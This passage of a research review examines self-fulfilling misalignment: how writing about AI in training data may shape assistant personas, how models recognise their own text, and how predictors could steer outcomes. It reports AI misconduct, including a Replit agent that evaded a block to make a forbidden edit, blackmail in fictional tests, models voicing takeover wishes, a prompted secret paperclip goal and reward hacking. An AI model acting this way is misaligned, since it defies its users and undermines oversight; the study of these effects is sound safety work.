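Turner also sees a suspicious match between the misbehaviour researchers now find and what people had predicted online. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives Turner's three explanations: the writers were right, researchers find what they look for, or the writing caused the behaviour. A science fiction writer who commented on the article favoured the first. Power and survival help with almost any goal, so a capable AI could start pursuing them without having read about them. The match alone therefore does little to show that the writing caused the behaviour. Turner called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real.

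### Learning behaviour from descriptions

The hypothesis requires that a model trained on a description of how an AI behaves can then behave that way. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, showed that this can happen. They trained models on many paraphrases of statements about invented chatbots, such as one saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. When a prompt said that the model was Pangolin and asked in English about the weather, the model replied in German that it was sunny. Berglund and colleagues checked ten answers per task for one simple prompt and found none in which the model recited the description first.

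The models could also combine statements. After training on text that included the fact that a company called Latent makes Pangolin, a model answered in German when the prompt identified it only as Latent's AI. Real assistants are in a similar position, since they can usually give their own name and maker, and the internet contains a lot of writing about both.

Marks and colleagues discuss a related 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues on a real model, Llama Nemotron. The training documents described the model as adding type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during evaluation. After training, the model added them when it had direct or indirect evidence that it was being evaluated.

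Inference in the other direction, from behaviour to identity, was much less reliable. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models that had read descriptions of several chatbots saw examples of one chatbot's behaviour and had to say which chatbot they were. They mostly struggled, except for GPT-4o with the chatbot Pangolin. A model that happens to act like an AI it has read about may therefore not conclude that it is that AI, although today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o.

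These experiments show that the mechanism exists, but not how strong it is in ordinary assistants. Nothing in the models' other training discouraged them from answering in German, whereas developers train assistants not to deceive or harm people.

### The assistant as a character

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues in February 2026, explains why descriptions of AI assistants might shape them. In this model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant persona. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply, and a description of the assistant is also evidence about its character.

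This account fits some surprising results. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code that users had asked for, it also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not misbehave more broadly, because it was then just following instructions. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also started saying that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

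Even harmless facts can identify a character. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on a person's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as Hitler, although the training data would have passed a thorough safety check.

The persona account came after most of these results, and it might have explained the opposite results too. If training on insecure code had only made models careless, its proponents could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Evidence from inside the networks is less open to this objection. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity that strongly controls this broad misbehaviour and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

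Marks and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by writing that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips. They think the model produced a goal that would suit an AI character with a secret.

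The example shows where the model got the goal's content, but not that it had a secret goal before the researchers wrote one into its reasoning. An assistant adopting such a goal without this prompting would be stronger evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment.

### Writing better characters

Self-fulfilling alignment is the idea that if bad depictions of AI make assistants worse, good ones might make them better. Marks and colleagues propose generating stories in which AI systems behave admirably, then adding them to the pretraining text or using them in midtraining. They cite an experiment from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) as support.

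New stories may be most useful for traits that a good assistant might need but few existing characters have, such as accepting shutdown or modification, being at ease without lasting memory, and cooperating with many copies of itself. Marks and colleagues see Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, partly as an attempt to create a new kind of AI character for the model to draw on.

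The blogger nostalgebraist developed a similar idea in the essay *the void* (2025) and the discussion that followed, proposing that developers write the assistant as a good character and then treat it with the respect and limited trust such a character would deserve. nostalgebraist also advises against teaching an assistant to think of itself as a next-token predictor, because the assistant is the character that the network predicts. A character whose only known trait is that it predicts itself could behave in almost any way.

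Developers could also filter out existing stories and papers about misaligned AI, or label them as bad examples so that the model learns to treat them differently. According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problematic text, whereas a model trained on labelled examples might learn to recognise bad ones that nobody had labelled. Turner also suggests giving good data more weight and using gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network.

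Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests a second possible benefit of filtering. A model that has never read about security measures would have to work out for itself how to defeat them, and might make mistakes that reveal its intentions. But a commenter on *Alignment Pretraining* warns that ignorance could make matters worse. A model that knows nothing about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) may still discover it during reinforcement learning, and would then be less able to recognise it as wrong and correct it. Developers who want AI systems to do alignment research also need them to understand how alignment fails.

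In 2025, before writing about the persona selection model, Marks doubted that good depictions of AI would help much. Developers cannot check everything a model does, so they will sometimes reward bad behaviour, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Those rewards would teach the model that its character is less admirable than the stories suggest. Users can also present an assistant with evidence, true or false, that people are its enemies. Marks expected most of the protection to come from post-training for such situations.

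### The case that later training matters more

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become misaligned. Some readers objected that publishing it could help cause the misalignment it described. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025), arguing that pretraining has only a minor influence on an assistant's values.

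The group points to Claude, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be and very little like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal welfare, although most people who write online care less about these subjects and most fictional robots have other interests. Even unintended traits, such as flattering users, more often come from what post-training rewarded than from pretraining text.

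Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks should matter more as developers use more of it. The AI Futures Project expects that practice at succeeding will produce a drive to succeed and gain power, even if the tasks are only mathematics and programming. Its example is an AI agent from the software company Replit that edited a file after its users had told it not to. When Replit blocked the agent's access, it wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit.

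In 2025 the group suggested, citing an analysis by Epoch AI, that this training would grow from 1–10% of the computing used to 50% by 2026. The group acknowledged that it knew of no formal argument linking a stage's share of computing to its share of influence over values.

The group accepts that an experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic produced self-fulfilling misalignment. But the researchers trained the model on the documents after pretraining, which made the documents much more prominent than they would have been in the middle of a pretraining collection. The group also cites the effect of further post-training in the same study.

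A single essay or scenario adds very little to the thousands of stories about good and bad AI systems, and millions about good and bad people, that models train on. The AI Futures Project thinks the benefit of getting people to consider the future of AI far outweighs the effect of one more story. It allows for an exception if a scenario proves so accurate that an AI recognises itself in it. One expert told the group that text about a specific, named model is more worrying than text about AI in general.

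If experiments eventually show a serious effect, the group argues, developers should clean their training data, because nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing misalignment. The group says a strong effect would be good news, because developers could then write a million stories about cooperative AI. It adds that nobody should switch on a superintelligence whose behaviour might depend on what people write about AI. It compares doing so to getting into a self-driving car that takes its destination from all human writing, then begging people never to mention Death Valley.

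Turner does not want people to censor their public discussion of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepted the claims in Turner's post but asked for a disclaimer. Turner at first thought a disclaimer would be too defensive, but later added a note telling readers to intervene in AI training, not in human conversations. Turner also doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of other tokens.

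The group is also unsure what goals training would produce. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems come to value power and other things useful for many purposes for their own sake. On the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The scenario's *AI Goals Forecast* acknowledges that current AI systems seem to absorb some goals from their training data.

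The example of Claude is good evidence about ordinary conversation, which post-training covers most thoroughly. A reader of the group's article objected that an AI in an unfamiliar situation may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* supports this objection, since it attributes Claude's blackmail in fictional tests largely to the pretrained model and to post-training that failed to discourage the behavior.

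### What post-training can distinguish

In a comment on *the void*, Hubinger also argued that post-training would outweigh the effect of text about misalignment. In Hubinger's example, a model has only two possible characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of misalignment might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, but post-training would shift it far more.

Two bits of evidence for the bad character multiply its odds by four. If its odds were 1 to 99, they would rise to 4 to 99. If post-training then supplied 20 bits of evidence for the good character, the odds of the bad one would fall to about 1 to 26 million, compared with about 1 to 104 million without the extra text. The text would still make the bad character's odds four times higher, but the risk would be negligible either way.

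A reply in the discussion of *the void* pointed out that many characters could pass the same post-training. One might be good, while another might behave well during training but have different aims. If both would always give the same replies in training, those replies could not show which character the model had become. If the odds for the deceptive character were 4 to 99 before post-training, they would still be 4 to 99 afterwards, however long it lasted. On this view, text about AI has little effect on behaviour during training but may determine which of these characters the model becomes.

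This reply identifies a gap in Hubinger's example, but the calculation assumes that training follows Bayes' rule exactly. Another participant, Vivek Hebbar, doubted that it does, and thought the strength of post-training reduced the worry by at most a factor of two.

Post-training meant to suppress one behaviour could also teach a model to deceive. The pseudonymous writer janus gave the example of Sydney, the erratic character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. If later models tended to imitate Sydney and developers penalised every mention of it, the models might learn to hide what they knew about Sydney instead of losing the tendency. janus would rather train a model to discuss Sydney openly and explain how it differs from that character.

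### Whether the character explains everything

If the assistant persona accounts for all of a system's behaviour, developers can make the system safe by giving that persona good intentions. Marks and colleagues do not know whether it does. One extreme is the "shoggoth" view, in which the network has aims of its own and only plays the assistant. The opposite extreme, which they call the operating system view, is that the network only runs the simulation and all the aims belong to characters within it.

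They also describe an intermediate possibility, a router that chooses between characters. If developers trained a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a well-informed character who lies. Or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics came up. In the second case, the system would deceive users although no character in it was lying, and better stories about honest AI might not prevent that.

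An assistant could also become harmful without intending to, because the model might be predicting a story in which a helpful AI gradually becomes corrupt, as the main character does in the television series *Breaking Bad*. Text about AI would still affect the assistant's behavior, but examining its current intentions would not reveal the danger.

Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters where it can, because a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals doesn't need to learn goal-directed behaviour again. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human examples. Much more post-training could therefore give a model goals that don't belong to any character. It could also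 change the assistant so much that it no longer resembled anyone in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues did not see their account become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think this could happen.

### What each side expects experiments to show

Turner wants researchers to scatter text about AI doom randomly through a pretraining dataset and see whether the effect remains strong. A fair test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with this text and one without, and give both the same post-training. The two positions imply different results for this experiment and for some variations on it.

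| Change in training | If expectations about AI matter | If later training dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter stories of misaligned AI through pretraining | More misbehaviour after post-training, especially in unfamiliar situations | Little or no difference after post-training |
| Add stories of admirable AI | Better behaviour, including in situations the stories do not cover | Any improvement fades as post-training increases |
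| Give fictional AIs an odd aim that no reward favours | The assistant sometimes pursues that aim | The assistant does not pursue it |
| Increase reinforcement learning on hard tasks | Misbehaviour still resembles the AIs in the text | Misbehaviour increasingly follows whatever earns reward |

Both sides can accept that, after thorough post-training, the models would behave almost identically in ordinary conversations. A test to settle the dispute would therefore have to put them in situations that post-training did not cover, such as acting as agents with tools and an opportunity to misbehave.

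## Whether models infer that an AI, or they themselves, wrote a text

The worries about misaligned authors and about self-prediction both depend on the assumption that a model can tell when an AI wrote the text it is continuing. Researchers can test parts of this assumption by measuring how much AI-written text is in training data, and by checking whether models treat text written by AIs, or by themselves, differently from human writing.

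### How much of the web AI systems write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained text that an AI had written or edited in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share was near zero before 2022 and has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use to train language models. It excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and anything behind a login.

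Programs that detect AI text miss some of it and wrongly flag some human writing. Visokay and colleagues estimated the rate of false alarms from pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, and the rate of misses from collections of text of known origin. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text. If a third of pages contain AI text, a detector with these error rates flags only about 27% of all pages, so the raw count is too low. In other languages, the detector caught 36% of AI text, which makes the estimates for those languages less reliable.

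The narrow interval probably understates the uncertainty. The estimate combines two detectors, but the second was barely better than chance on English web pages, so the result depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. However, a commercial detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags on those pages as mistakes.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages a month later is 32.8%. Both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Pew did not correct for detector errors, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. To do so, its detector, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, would have to miss more than 70% of AI text. The studies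 also set the detector's threshold differently, and Pew tested all the text on each page, while Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and similar material and discarded short pages.

The AI share is higher among new pages than across the whole web, because much of the web is old. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues took monthly samples from the Internet Archive for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). They found that by mid-2025, about 35% of newly published English-language websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew's figure is also 35%, for pages in the July 2026 snapshot with publication dates after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But only 10–15% of pages have a date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample.

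Graphite, a digital marketing agency, estimates that 49.9% of new articles in the first quarter of 2026 were mainly AI-generated. This share has stayed near 50% for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The estimate covers only news articles, blog posts and listicles. The AI-generated share of all pages can rise even while the share of new articles stays constant, because new articles add to an older and mostly human collection.

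If one text in three has an AI author, a passage must be more than twice as typical of AI systems as of people for an AI to be the more likely author. But the starting probability depends on the kind of page, and a good predictor should take that into account. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The share was 11.6% on the sites most central in the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. These figures don't measure how much of a model's training data has an AI author, because developers filter web pages before training and the figures include human writing that an AI edited.

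### The article by "an AI writer"

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their worry with a sample from a version of GPT-3.5. They gave the model the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article about job losses and possible misuse. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". They suggest that the model was by then assigning most of its probability to an AI author.

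The sample is weak evidence for this, as Hubinger and colleagues partly acknowledge. OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. The answer also depended on where the question appeared. When the same words came directly after the heading, the model continued with "Sophia", which is ambiguous because it is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot. When they came after the article, the model may have inferred an AI author from the text it had just written, or it may have learned that a byline in that form, so late in an article, usually belongs to an AI.

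The method doesn't support the claim about most of the probability. Hubinger and colleagues ran the model at zero temperature, which always selects the most probable next token. The probability of a human author is divided among thousands of names, so "an AI writer" could be more probable than any one of them even if the model assigned a higher total probability to human authors. The researchers also got different outputs when they repeated the test later. A better test would give a base model many human and AI articles on the same topics and compare the probabilities of different bylines.

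Detectors provide some indirect evidence that a base model could learn to recognise AI text. Open Pangram is a small version of Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, which its developer trained further to classify text. A network of this size can therefore learn to distinguish AI text from human writing. Ordinary pretraining encourages this because the two use words and punctuation at different rates, so a model that recognises AI text can adjust its predictions to match. For example, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes, which AI systems use heavily, are about twice as frequent online as in 2023. The model might still learn AI text only as a writing style, without connecting the style to what else an AI author would say.

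Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that an early version of the model adopted details from published transcripts of an earlier Claude that were in its training data. This suggests that a model can apply text from a related AI to itself. But the early version could have repeated those details because a new conversation resembled the transcripts, without inferring anything about who wrote them.

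AI assistants sometimes write as if they were human, even though their developers train them to identify themselves as AI. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues explain that the network draws on human characters when it predicts what the assistant will say. A model can therefore predict some of what a person would say even when it has overwhelming evidence that the speaker is an AI.

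### Asking models whether they wrote a text

A model keeps no memory of what it wrote in earlier conversations. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, notes that a model therefore has to rely on statistical regularities in the writing to recognise its own text.

Early tests gave conflicting results. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that several assistants, including Llama-2-7b-chat, could recognise their own summaries without special training. Assistants that were better at this also tended to prefer their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with work by Davidson and colleagues, who used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. The models they tested chose whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who wrote it. When a test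 asks a model to choose between two texts, a preference for one of them can therefore be mistaken for self-recognition.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten assistants, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and all ten models then judged every text. In one task, a model had to say whether it had written the text. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, because nine in ten texts came from other models. The models' average accuracy was lower, at 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered "yes", while GLM did so for nearly half of the texts.

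In the other task, the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten. They scored between 10% and 11% on both lengths, where chance was 10%. The GPT and Claude families received 94.0% of guesses on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones, although they had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated good writing with these families. GPT-5's reasoning once ruled out GPT-5 on the grounds that it had not been released yet. More generally, a model's pretraining text mostly predates the model, so it can contain a lot of writing by earlier AI systems but very little by the model itself.

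Chatbots sometimes name another company's model when a user asks what they are. This could happen because the training data contains transcripts of a popular chatbot, because the model was deliberately trained on that chatbot's answers, or because the chatbot's name is common in text about AI. Bai and colleagues mention the first two as possible reasons for the preference for GPT and Claude, but could not test either. Such mistakes are therefore poor evidence of how much AI-written text a model was trained on.

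A test on a single model had much more success. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and measured the probability that it would claim to have written them. The probability was 85–88% for its own summaries and near zero for human ones. But the model was about as likely to claim its base model's summaries as its own.

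The model also denied writing some of its own text. When G. told it to write as a librarian and later asked the ordinary assistant about the result, the assistant claimed the text as its own with 89% probability. The probability was 5% for text the model had written as a pirate. The model's answer seems to depend on whether a text sounds like the assistant, not on whether the same network produced it.

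G. then asked the question while the model was playing various characters. As the pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with 97% probability, but as the dragon, it claimed the pirate's with only 30%. For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of a claim was how much less uncertain the model was about the text when playing that character than when acting as the assistant. G. suggests that the model applies a version of Bayes' rule, comparing the character with the assistant as the default alternative. This would be a limited form of the weighing of possible authors described in the authorship argument. The evidence is only correlational, and a rule based on it predicted the claims of characters not used to derive it only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.47.

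The poor scores in Bai and colleagues' test are also out of date as a guide to current assistants. Desai and colleagues show that a strong assistant can now recognise a company's models by their writing. A model that knows which company made it could use this ability to recognise text from its own family, though it might not be able to tell its own text from that of other models in the family.

### Recognition without a question

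A model might also respond to its own text when nobody asks about authorship. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

Here *p<sub>v</sub>* is the probability the model gives to token *v*. An entropy of *H* is equivalent to choosing among *e<sup>H</sup>* equally likely tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's median entropy was 0.02 when it wrote chat replies, equivalent to barely more than one token, and 1.74 on ordinary web text, equivalent to nearly six.

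The texts in that comparison differed in subject and format as well as authorship. G. and Lindsey therefore had each of five assistants read all five assistants' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every assistant had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other assistant's. The effect was absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

Base models showed almost no such effect. Versions of OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters, were compared across successive stages of training, each tested on its own text. The base model was no less uncertain about its own text than about text from other models. After training on example conversations, the model showed the effect, but only when the text appeared as the assistant's reply. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to other formats, and reinforcement learning then strengthened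 it.

Lower entropy does not prove that a model represents a text as its own, because a simpler mechanism can also produce it. G. and Lindsey found that a run of unsurprising tokens makes even a base model more confident about what comes next. When they sampled from a base model at low temperature, which favours its most probable tokens, its entropy fell as the text grew longer, but at the ordinary temperature it stayed about the same. This mechanism involves no idea of authorship, and it could account for at least part of the effect in assistants.

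Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of recognition. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but wrote the first words of the reply themselves, such as "Haggis is". The model finished the reply and then had to say whether someone else had supplied the opening. In five subject areas where this worked reliably, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone else had.

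G. and Lindsey then replaced the network's stored record of the question with that of a question specifically about haggis. The model's probability that someone had supplied the opening fell below 1% in four of the areas and to 16% in the fifth. The model had apparently compared the reply with what it had intended to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* reports a similar comparison between a model's earlier intentions and its text. This kind of recognition depends on records from the current conversation, so it would not help a model recognise its own writing on a web page.

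### Predicting one's own behaviour

Recognising a text is different from knowing in advance what one will write. G. and Lindsey describe a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour. It predicted that behaviour better than a stronger model trained on the same records, which suggests that a model has some access to its own tendencies beyond what an observer could learn from those records.

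A model can have that access without a detailed picture of itself. When asked how it would answer a question, it could begin to work out the answer and report the result, a process another model cannot run. If it also recognised its own text, it would know which continuation to expect, and this would be enough to create the problem of self-prediction.

Post-training also makes models easier to predict. G. and Lindsey gave a base model and its assistant version eight open prompts, such as the one about food, and sampled 50 replies to each. On every prompt, the assistant's replies were more concentrated on a single topic. This would help anyone predict the assistant, so it cannot by itself explain why Binder and colleagues' model predicted itself better than the stronger model did.

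### Why recognising may be easier than writing

If a model predicted text perfectly, its writing would be statistically identical to real documents, and nothing in the text could reveal that the model had written it. Hubinger and colleagues expect real models to fall short of this because some properties of text are easier to check than to produce. One of their examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A model asked to continue a document that lists the two primes would have to make them up. It could then multiply them to discover that they were wrong, which is far easier than finding the right ones. The error would be evidence that a system like itself wrote the document, although a person could also have made the numbers up.

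Less obvious differences can add up over a long text. If each token raises the natural logarithm of the odds of a machine author by only 0.01 on average, 1,000 tokens raise it by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A model that could detect such a difference while choosing each token could also correct it, so the most persistent signs should be those that can be detected only after more of the text is written. Hubinger and colleagues note that for some kinds of problem, producing may be easier than checking.

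A model that recognises its own writing could disregard where the text came from and predict what would follow if the same text had appeared on the internet. It could instead conclude that the next words will be whatever it writes, which makes any continuation correct. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably prevent models from recognising their own writing, so they would rather train models to disregard its source. They are unsure which response ordinary training favours.

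A model that recognises it is reading a prompt faces a similar choice. It could predict what would happen if the situation in the prompt were real, or how a person would continue writing the prompt. The second is more plausible if the training data includes collections of prompts.

Post-training also guides what an assistant writes, so recognising its own text matters less for an assistant than for a base model, which is guided only by predictive accuracy. The base models that G. and Lindsey tested showed almost no sign of recognition, but they were much weaker than today's leading models. Recognition in assistants grew with model size, so stronger base models may show more of it.

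## Whether predictors steer outcomes, and how the incentive could be removed

A model that recognises its own forecasts could choose them for their effects. Whether it does so depends on what it learned in training.

### What historical text leaves open

Historical text doesn't determine whether a model learns to use its influence on outcomes or to ignore it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi and Johannes describe several rules that an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, could use to choose forecasts. These rules would all fit historical data equally well.

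| Rule the model might learn | Behaviour once people act on its answers |
|---|---|
| Report the estimated probabilities | No preference among forecasts that would come true |
| Make the current forecast as accurate as possible | Picks forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict |
| Maximise total accuracy over all forecasts | Steers people towards asking many easy questions |
| Minimise total error over all forecasts | Steers people towards asking fewer questions |
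| Make earlier forecasts come true | Uses later answers to bring about what it has already forecast |

Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting is simple, which gives some reason to expect it, and they find it plausible that models will by default optimize only for the current forecast. But they know of no way to check this or to train for it.

Hubinger and colleagues add that the training text includes writing by forecasters who allow for their own influence. A central bank, for instance, words its forecasts carefully because markets will react to them, and a model has to account for this reasoning to predict what the bank will publish. Whether the model would apply the same reasoning to its own forecasts depends on how it generalises from old text to a situation it did not face in training.

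### Feedback through later training data

Jan Kulveit argues that models will not stay in that position, because their outputs increasingly affect the text that later models train on. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), an essay based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, draws on active inference, a theory from cognitive science. In this theory, an organism can reduce its prediction errors by changing its beliefs to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit its beliefs.

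Language models clearly do the first of these in training. Their outputs also change what text exists, because people publish them, carry out plans the models suggest, and pick up their phrases and concepts. According to Kulveit's *Bridging Predictive Minds*, current models lack a tight connection between acting and perceiving the results. Training on live data or giving models internet access would tighten this connection. Even without such changes, each new generation of models trains on text that earlier ones influenced.

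The essay gives the example of a model that finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model contains the computation that produced the explanation, it will predict those papers well, so training will strengthen that computation. Over time, training could favour computations that had made the world's text more like the model's own. This does not require the model to want anything. The essay labels this part of the argument speculative.

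Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of web pages now contain AI text, so the loop is no longer speculative. But the example does not show that training rewards influence itself. The papers already exist when the next model trains, and it gets the same credit for predicting them whether or not its predecessor inspired them. Training never compares this world with one where the explanation failed to spread. Ideas that spread will become more common in models, as they do among people, but that does not mean a model chooses an output because it will spread.

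Feedback also doesn't have to carry models further and further from the human input. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Watch time then depends partly on the video's quality, *f*\*, and partly on the platform's last prediction, *f<sub>t</sub>*. If the platform repeatedly retrains its model, the predictions follow

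$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

where *α* is the weight of quality, *β* is the strength of the feedback and *δ* is a penalty in training that pulls predictions towards zero. Suppose that quality has a weight of 0.2 and the feedback a strength of 1.5. Without a penalty, the predictions grow forever. With a penalty of 1, they settle at 0.4 times the quality, wherever they started. The platform then ranks the videos correctly, even though its own influence is much stronger than that of quality.

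The predictions are still wrong, because actual watch time is 0.8 times the quality, twice what the model predicts. The ranking can also be wrong if some videos respond more strongly to promotion than others. Hardt extends the approach to language models that train on a mixture of real and generated text, and works out when the starting model stops having an influence. A steady supply of human writing could therefore keep later models close to human text. However, the result applies to retraining on whatever data arrives, not to models that deliberately choose their outputs.

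### Learners that changed their own data

Experiments on much simpler systems show that the training method can determine whether a learner exploits its influence over its future data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed small tests in which a learner can improve its score by changing the data it will later face.

In one test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the present guess worse, but it fixes the other number at exactly zero in the next round, which makes the next guess easier. Learners that used ordinary gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network to reduce its loss, did not exploit this.

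The results changed when Krueger and colleagues kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners then often sacrificed present accuracy for easier predictions later.

Another test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Defecting raises its present reward by 0.5 but lowers its next reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues programmed the learner to count only the present reward, so it should always defect. It almost always defected under ordinary training, but with population-based training it often cooperated with its future self.

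This happened even when selection took place after every step, so looking further ahead cannot fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it is now receiving the reward for that and looks worth copying.

The correlation can mislead a learner without any selection between learners. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers chose starting conditions that made this possible. Without those conditions, the learner always defected.

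Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users came back more often if they liked what the site showed them. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused additional change only when accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit their influence on users.

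A remedy called context swapping moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner received the benefit of its investments. In the small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to almost normal levels. However, with ten learners and selection at every step, up to 20% of choices were still cooperative. Context swapping did not help in the news simulation, where the copies diverged and needed different recommendations.

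These learners were tiny, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into every environment, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often language models would steer events. They do show that a developer can't rely on a short-sighted objective alone to prevent steering. A company that releases several versions of a model and keeps the one whose forecasts turn out best applies a similar kind of selection. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, makes the same point about economic competition and warns that a model might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.

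### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The best-known remedy is the counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. After the oracle answers a question, a random draw decides whether people will see the answer. Usually they do, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event, and rewards the oracle automatically with a proper scoring rule. If *F* is the quantity in question and *E* is the event that the answer stays hidden, the best answer is

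$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$$

The oracle forecasts the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads its answer. The answer cannot affect *F* in that world, so there is only one correct forecast. The oracle would also gain nothing by manipulating its readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram of two parallel worlds, in which the reward depends only on the world where the answer stays unread.

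Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. When people saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when the forecast was hidden, but not when it was public.

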